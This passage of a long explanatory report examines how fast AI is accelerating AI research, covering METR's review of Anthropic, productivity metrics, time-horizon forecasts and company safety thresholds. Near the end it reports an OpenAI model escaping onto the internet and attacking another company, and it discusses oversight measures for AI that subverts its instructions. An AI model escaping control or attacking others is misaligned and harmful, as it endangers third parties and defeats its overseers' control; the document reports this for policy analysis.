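The square-root rule is a middle case. If clever researchers can make up for a lack of chips by choosing better experiments, the loop is stronger than the rule implies. If every idea needs a large test run, extra researchers soon add almost nothing. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using a decade of data from four AI companies. In their basic model, labour and compute could replace each other, but when they allowed for experiments growing along with the best AI models, each needed the other.

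The model also omits other factors, some of which could slow research and some of which could speed it up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) mentions the friction of fitting AI into real work. It also points out that AI systems might become better researchers than people, whereas the model treats a doubling of A as twice as many researchers of the same quality.

So theory provides a condition but not a usable measurement of where AI stands. The alternative is to look inside a company and measure whether progress has sped up.

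### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt so far took place at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

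The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

A historical comparison like this can't show by itself that AI caused the change, so METR had to rule out other causes. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

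If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, the speed-up from AI is about 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) draw the same figure from METR's report. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses this at the top, along with Anthropic's explanation that the material could help other AI developers move faster. The removed material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points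 out that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing. METR did publish its conclusion that it found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

The hidden evidence may well be stronger than the index, but it isn't conclusive. METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations, and its staff disagreed about some of them.

### Other explanations for the doubling

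A claim that progress has doubled in speed needs a scale with equal intervals, so Lewis's objection to capability indexes applies here too. METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, instead measured progress in effective compute, meaning how many times more compute developers would have needed to match a newer model using an older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. A factor of ten means the same at any level of ability. But nobody will spend a fortune retraining a frontier model with obsolete methods, so researchers have to estimate the factor indirectly.

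The result also falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

nostalgebraist (2024) gives another reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, in response to METR's report. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic's change may just be the same improvement in training a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's change, because the agents of the time weren't good enough.

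This would explain the lower figure for all developers, whose earlier trend already includes OpenAI's faster pace. It also fits METR's view that other factors played a large part at first. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI now causes most of the acceleration, but the reasons for that judgement are redacted. On the public evidence, nostalgebraist's explanation is a serious alternative.

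*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar effect in company revenues. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic's grew tenfold a year. Combined growth accelerated because Anthropic made up an increasing share of the total.

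The change might also have been partly a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data fitted quite well with a large step when Anthropic introduced its bigger Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued only against a jump with no change in the trend. Mowshowitz notes that the case for a jump alone is reasonable based only on released models, but fails once unreleased ones are included. An outsider relying on public releases could therefore have reached the wrong answer even with sound statistical methods.

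### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Progress comes from bigger training runs and from better algorithms, and AI's help with research speeds up only the improvement of algorithms. If the two had contributed equally, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If algorithms had contributed two thirds, they would have to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

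Better algorithms in turn depend on labour and on compute for experiments. By the square-root rule, tripling the output with the same chips takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Research also has diminishing returns, which r describes. A company that has moved faster for several months has used up its easy improvements sooner, so it needs still more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates the total at tenfold.

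A tenfold speed-up here means that researchers would do everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and talking to each other, which is a lot more than having ten assistants. Cotra finds it striking that Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain.

The agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. A few months earlier, Anthropic had cited a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, if this were true, the company would be equally happy with no AI and technical staff who worked four times as fast, and judged this very unlikely. By Cotra's own formula, a fourfold gain in labour would double the pace of algorithmic progress and make overall progress only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, before any diminishing returns. So whether METR's factor of two is believable depends partly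 on whether employees can judge how much AI helps them.

### Staff surveys and lines of code

Developers probably can't judge well how much AI speeds them up. In METR's earlier trial, AI slowed developers down by about a fifth, but they believed afterwards that it had sped them up by about a fifth.

Anthropic nevertheless used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, as part of its argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. The survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and their framing could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had asked mainly whether AI could automate research completely, so its argument overlooked the danger of a large speed-up before that point.

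METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low, because its own tests and several weeks of public use supported that conclusion. Without that evidence, METR would probably have rejected it. Much of Anthropic's other evidence was also private, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

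In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added eight times as many lines of code a day to the company's software as they had before 2025. A line count looks more objective than a survey, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, asked how much could still be learned from the eightfold figure (Kwa 2026). Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, and the other parts become the bottleneck as coding gets faster. If coding takes a third of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the same mix of work takes 71% as long, so the researcher completes only 1.4 times as many projects and produces only 1.4 times as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that coding has become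 more than eight times as fast or that researchers have moved towards projects that use more code.

Kwa estimated the researchers' gain from coding agents using several standard economic models of this adjustment, and every estimate was above twofold. In one common model, output is multiplied by the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. With an eightfold increase in code, output rises by a factor of 8^(1/3), or exactly 2, if coding is one third of the work, and by about 2.8 if it is half.

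The weak point is Kwa's stated assumption that a line of code does as much, and is worth as much, as it used to. AI can write long programs where a person would have written short ones, and people ask AI for things they would never have bothered to write themselves. If half the new lines are padding, the gain for a share of one third falls to 4^(1/3), or 1.6. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling, and only Claude had checked the mathematics.

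The share of code that AI writes is a still worse measure. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software. An 80% share could mean that the company produces five times as much code as before, if engineers still write as much as they did, or the same amount, if Claude only writes what engineers would have written. The share also can't exceed 100%, so it saturates like a benchmark, possibly well before research is automated.

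### What Google and OpenAI report

The share of code written by AI can be a poor guide to how much AI speeds up AI research. In October 2026, AI was writing most of Google's production code, but Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its own AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

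Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (reported in The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Something may have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or both may describe the same modest effect. A speed-up of 1.2 could be too small to distinguish from noise in an index and still feel major to someone inside the laboratory. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without a figure from Google.

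OpenAI's account from November reports how often agents finish jobs, which implies little about how much they speed up research. As a rough calculation, suppose that jobs of two to eight hours took up half of a researcher's week and that agents did 40% of them, about the October rate, without taking up any human time. The researcher would save a fifth of the week and work 1.25 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if agents mostly failed at the part of the work that delayed everything else, and larger if researchers also used them to run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

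Counting agent labour doesn't measure the speed-up well either. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday would mean a fourfold increase in labour if an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, but the company's own success rates show that it is often worth less.

### Is there a target?

Theory gives no threshold for the speed-up. Anthropic's safety policy singles out a doubling of progress due to AI, which is a sensible round number, but the growth model doesn't behave differently at 2. A company with a speed-up of 2 could slow towards its old pace as improvements got harder to find if its r were low, while a company with a speed-up of 1.5 could be about to accelerate rapidly if its r were high.

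In fusion, the closest counterpart to a speed-up of 2 is probably the point where a plasma starts to burn, at a Q of about 5. The total heating is then twice what the external heaters supply. At a Q of 3.5 it is 1.7 times what they supply, the same multiple as the AI speed-up that Lifland and colleagues infer. The comparison is loose, but it shows how a speed-up of 1.7 can be important and still leave AI research dependent on people. METR found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

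In a tokamak, though, physicists can calculate how much further Q has to rise and what would raise it. The same calculation for AI research depends on r and on how well AI can replace scarce chips, the quantities with the worst estimates.

### Who can read the meter

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much outsiders' knowledge of the speed-up can depend on access to private information. The company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it was less definite in private. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

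A gap of 0.03 is meaningless in a measurement this uncertain, but "less than two" and "about two" give readers very different impressions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judges that the public version of the report understated the acceleration. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had at least told the public it was becoming less sure of its assessment because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate.

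When Livermore announces a value of Q, it gives the laser energy and the fusion energy, so anyone can check the ratio. Publishing those numbers doesn't help a rival build a better laser. But evidence about how a company is speeding up its AI research might well help a competitor do the same, which could make everyone less safe. Anthropic's reason for the redactions therefore has some merit. The problem will probably get worse, because the most informative evidence is often the most useful to competitors.

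One way round this is to report indicators that show the extent of automation without revealing methods. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures and want companies to start tracking them now. Some would come straight from a company's accounts, such as the number of researchers, how it divides its compute between uses, and the share of its research budget spent on equipment rather than people. If AI is replacing researchers, spending should shift from salaries to chips. Other measures would take more work, such as recording how researchers spend their time or running trials that compare people with AI on the same research tasks.

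Several of the measures concern oversight, meaning whether people still understand the research and can control it. Companies would record which high-stakes decisions they leave to AI, what their AI systems have permission to do, how many errors get past human reviewers, and when an AI system tries to subvert its instructions. Chan and colleagues also want separate figures for safety research, because AI could speed it up less than capabilities research.

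They don't expect companies to publish everything. Governments could collect the sensitive figures in confidence and release industry totals, while outside researchers could estimate headcounts and compute use from public sources. But industry totals would hide a single company racing ahead, as Anthropic's growth shows, so a government official or independent auditor would need to see each company's figures.

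None of the fourteen measures the speed-up precisely, and Chan and colleagues recommend reading them together. For example, if a company handed more high-stakes decisions to AI while its reviewers found more defects in AI-written research, it would have good reason to worry, whether its speed-up was 1.3 or 3.

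## Forecasting from measured trends and from announced dates

Few forecasters can see an AI company's internal evidence, so most extend a public trend until it reaches a level they care about. The calculation is short, but choosing the level and judging whether the trend will last are much harder.

### From 27 hours to a work-month

Full-time work comes to about 167 hours a month. In the November report by Kinniment and colleagues, the longest time horizon of any public model was 27 hours, so reaching 167 hours would take:

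log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 2.6 doublings

At METR's current rate of 3.6 months per doubling, that means nine to ten months, or about September 2027. At METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, it means 18 months, or about June 2028.

An error in the 27-hour figure would matter less. ErnestScribbler found that the figure could be off by a factor of 2.3, which would move the September date by about four months in either direction.

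The choice of target matters most. Nobody has shown that anything in particular happens at 167 hours, and other targets are just as reasonable. The table assumes that a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which was roughly true of GPT-5.

| Target | Success rate | Date at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours) | 50% | January 2027 | March 2027 |
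| Work-month (167 hours) | 50% | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 80% | May 2028 | October 2029 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 50% | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 80% | June 2029 | November 2031 |

One measurement therefore supports dates almost five years apart.

Cotra doubts that the longest targets mean much. Several people can usefully split up a month-long project, though not the debugging of one failing test, and a year-long project may be little more than a bundle of shorter ones. If so, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. But if it works even partly, the dates in the last rows of the table are too late.

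### What the trend could have told a forecaster in 2025

In March 2025, the best horizon was about 50 minutes and METR's headline doubling time was seven months. METR also noted that the pace might have risen in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026. Here is what each rate would have predicted for November 2026, twenty months later:

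| Doubling time | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 hours |
| 5 months | 13 hours |
| 4 months | 27 hours |
| 3 months | 85 hours |

The actual figure was 27 hours, though on a different set of tasks. A forecaster who extrapolated from the six points and took the middle of the range would have been exactly right, partly by luck. The more cautious choice, the trend with the most data, would have given less than a quarter of the actual figure.

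*METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base and couldn't keep scaling it up once it took a large share of their computing budgets. As of November, METR's figures showed no slowdown.

Cotra faced the same choice in January 2026, when the best horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 because recent progress looked faster, and gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. METR then tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a suite with 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR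 could still measure it.

METR's November figure falls inside the January range and far below the March guess. That doesn't settle which forecast was better, because METR had moved to harder tasks in the meantime.

### Who was furthest off

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts covering the previous 18 months and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18.

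Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it on several questions. In August 2025, Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year earlier. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July.

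The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

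Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too low. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a value halfway between the fast and slow trends. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb quickly even when the pace of progress is steady.

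Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the median prediction was 60% and the best model got 72.6%.

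This is compatible with Todd's verdict, because an error in the growth rate compounds. If a forecaster assumes that horizons double every seven months when they really double every 3.6 months, the forecast will be too low by a factor of about three after one year and about nine after two.

Todd's list is also heavy on mathematics, coding and revenue, where progress was fastest. Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Scoring forecasts early can also make progress look too slow. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt noted that time horizons could plausibly have reached eight hours by then, whereas GPT-5's was only 2 hours 17 minutes. That was a sensible reason to expect slower progress, but within six months Opus 4.6 had passed eight hours.

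### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The writers thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Many readers nonetheless took the title as a prediction.

The group also maintains a quantitative model. Its original version predicted when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters chose the time horizon that such an AI would need, then used METR's trend to work out how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon.

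Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". One is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one year. That change alone brings the date forward by almost six months at METR's current rate, and by eleven months at the original rate. The same update moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new estimates of the doubling time.

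The other weakness is that people disagree about whether each doubling will come faster than the last. Suppose the next one takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time. The 80% horizon would then reach a work-year in about 21 months, instead of 31 at a steady rate, and would become infinite after three years. The data so far can't rule out either possibility.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They subtract 1 before extrapolating, since an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. If the uplift were 1.5 and the part above 1 doubled every six months, that part would grow from 0.5 to 4 in a year and a half, for an uplift of 5. Coding uplift is closer than a time horizon to what the forecasters care about, but its inputs are much worse, because they depend largely on engineers'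 reports of their own productivity.

### What moved the November forecast

The August update changed the group's dates only slightly. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues moved them much earlier. They now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

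They tried several methods, which mostly gave similar dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
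| Group's full model, limited to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods draw on METR's report or Anthropic's own figures. If METR attributed too much of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, several of the dates would move together.

The February date also depends on a model that may be wrong. The model simulates many possible futures, each with its own values for the uncertain quantities, and Lifland and colleagues kept only those that matched METR's estimate. The model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. If that low probability reflects an error in the model, the few futures that fit are a poor guide to what comes next. The group looked for an error but reached no firm conclusion. To its credit, it bases its final forecast on more than the model's output.

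*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the starting point. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. If Anthropic's experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, that alone would make progress about 1.24 times as fast, leaving less of the acceleration for AI's help to explain.

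Tadepalli also checks what the reported productivity gains would imply. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of headcount to keep the newest models. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That figure probably understates AI's total help, since OpenAI asked people to compare the newest models with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI. But it is so far below seven that Anthropic's informal polls look unreliable.

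Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Tadepalli points out that METR's report contains little information about this. Automating AI research might not be enough to produce such an AI if other fields lack the training data.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot. This seems fair, because the November evidence justifies an earlier date than August's, but one heavily redacted report is weak support for calling 2027 likely.

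### What company leaders announced

Company leaders seldom explain how they arrive at a date, so outsiders can judge them only on results. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions, not all of them by company leaders. By September 2026 it counted one hit and four misses, with six still open. The hit was a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. These are the four misses, together with two predictions from elsewhere:

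| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton: radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic: AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Missed, though Claude now writes over 80% of Anthropic's |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI: agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed, though OpenAI's researchers now use agents heavily |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
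| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI: AI research intern by September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic: artificial general intelligence within five years (reported April 2025) | Open |

One success in five sounds much worse than Todd's "only a little" too optimistic. But the ledger covers the most publicized predictions, which are probably bolder than average, and it counts near misses the same as large ones. Amodei and Altman look roughly a year early, which fits Todd's rule, while Hinton and Musk were wrong by much more.

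Other predictions are hard to score. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Anthony Aguirre's prediction that humanity has "about a year or two left" to decide whether to replace itself with machines. No event would show that the time for deciding had run out. The journalist Kevin Roose predicted that a company would claim, probably in 2026 or 2027, to have built artificial general intelligence. Anyone can check whether a company has made that claim, but the claim alone would not show that it was true.

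### Why ignoring insiders worked for fusion

For decades, it would have been right to ignore fusion researchers' dates for a power plant, but anyone who dismissed AI companies' claims in early 2025 would have been badly wrong about mathematics, coding and revenue. A general rule of distrusting insiders therefore doesn't carry over well from fusion to AI.

Perhaps AI insiders know more. They see models months before the public, and they know what their companies have budgeted for the next training run. Mowshowitz takes roughly this view, and asks why people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. The difference between leaders and outside experts in Todd's scoring is also some evidence for this view, although the leaders didn't answer the same formal questions as everyone else.

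AI leaders may instead have mostly succeeded at easier predictions. Their most accurate ones were about the next model or the next year's sales, which depend on methods that already work. Fusion researchers were fairly good at that kind of prediction too. TFTR produced its first plasma only about a year and a half late, but it never broke even, and the demonstration plant was never built. The AI predictions most like those of a fusion plant are about general intelligence and superintelligence. Musk's is the only one of these in the table whose date has passed, and it was wrong.

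Both explanations are probably partly right, but the second matters more for the dates that worry people. Inside knowledge of the next model shouldn't help much in predicting a machine that needs methods nobody has invented. The fusion planners' dates also assumed budgets that Congress refused, whereas AI companies have so far got the investment they counted on. Applying Todd's rule to the five-year predictions would give a range of roughly 2030 to 2040, but there is no evidence that its discount, which worked for six-month claims, also works for five-year ones.

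### Finding the step that failed

A forecast with intermediate milestones can be found wrong early, and the missed milestone shows where, whereas an announced date usually can't be scored until it arrives. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions with events after less than a year. They found that progress on the measurable quantities was about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, 33 months after its publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take 51 months, until mid-2029, and at 75% it would take 44 months, until the end of 2028.

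The separate milestones are more useful than the average. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd. Yet Naam calculates that the scenario's task horizons at 80% success are 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work. This ratio has the same weaknesses as Naam's other 80% comparisons, but the scenario's horizons are probably too long. Customers have paid for AI sooner than *AI 2027* projected, even though agents remain much less reliable on real jobs than it assumed.

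Cotra also forecast whether AI would succeed at ten particular tasks by December 2026, two in each of five categories that included logistics, video and mathematics. In each category, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of succeeding at one task and about a 20% chance at a harder one. One of the easier tasks was to play a video game such as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checked all ten in August. If the probabilities were well chosen, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Success at all ten would suggest that Cotra had again been too cautious, and the results by category would show where.

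A forecaster can also list in advance the signs that would distinguish a fast path from a slow one. Around the start of 2025, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* listed superhuman scores on very hard benchmarks, agents that stay coherent for hours, and successful training on tasks without clear right answers as signs of a fast path. The first two have largely happened. The third is lagging, since METR and Epoch AI still find models weak at designing useful evaluations and producing finished office work. A single predicted date for general intelligence would not have shown this difference.

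One step in a forecast from *METR Time Horizons* seems to have failed. Although it expected a slowdown, it estimated that if the pace of early 2026 continued through 2027, models would have horizons of about six months in early 2028, which would probably be enough to double the speed of AI companies' research. METR's assessment suggests that Anthropic had already nearly doubled its research pace by October 2026, mostly because of AI, when the best public models had horizons of about 27 hours. Six months of work is roughly 1,000 hours, more than five doublings from 27, and Anthropic's unreleased models are unlikely to be that far ahead. Unless METR's estimate is badly wrong, the trend in horizons continued but the assumed link between horizons and research speed was wrong. Lifland and colleagues already had reason to distrust that kind of link in August, when they began extrapolating uplift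 directly.

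## Turning a measurement into a safety trigger

A company that notices a dangerous ability six months late can't fix the mistake the way a forecaster revises a date, because the ability has already gone six months without the safeguards. A rule for when safety measures must start therefore needs more than a forecast does: a threshold written in words, a test that approximates that threshold, a margin for error, a required action, and someone who checks that the company follows the rule.

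The rules for AI that automates AI research show how hard these parts are to get right. Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, at version 3.4 since 8 July 2026. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and updated it in April 2025. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach, alongside a new document on legal requirements. Google DeepMind has a similar document, the Frontier Safety Framework.

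### Describing the danger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to cross the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research explains much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

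Anthropic explains the doubling in terms of effective compute, which combines bigger training runs with better algorithms. Suppose that in a normal year compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. Two normal years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if that gain comes in one year. If compute only triples that year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years.

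That is fairly exact, but it took Anthropic several attempts. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, and in March 2025 it split the threshold in two, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatic acceleration. The February 2026 rewrite of the policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explains that readers could take this to mean either doubling the rate of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers, which is a much lower threshold. In April, Anthropic revised the policy to specify the rate of progress.

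In July Anthropic changed the threshold again to settle a harder case. Suppose new ideas become so scarce that progress would halve without AI, and AI doubles it back to the old rate. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, something it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". The decision makes sense for that purpose, but half of all progress in this example depends on AI, and people could lose track of how the research works without AI crossing the threshold.

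OpenAI set a higher threshold. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, self-improvement becomes "critical" when AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A company whose rate of progress had tripled would be well past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's fivefold one. OpenAI would also count a superhuman AI research scientist as critical. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that models are already superhuman at some narrow tasks, and that OpenAI never explains what more a superhuman research scientist would have to do.

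Vague wording matters most when something has gone wrong. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, experts disagreed about whether it had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). One thought the threshold might require a more severe vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network replied that if this incident didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Physicists also argued about what ignition meant, but once they chose a definition, anyone could check a shot against it.

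### Tests that can only rule danger out

Companies can't test directly for a doubling of progress before it happens, so they test for simpler abilities that a model would need first. Anthropic's early tests of autonomy used tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Failing at a few hours of programming shows that a model can't replace a research department, but a model may pass every such test and still be unable to run a research project.

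METR's time horizons for the best models passed through that two-to-eight-hour range between August 2025 and February 2026. By then Anthropic had decided that autonomy at that level did not justify stronger safeguards by itself. In 2024 it had turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing.

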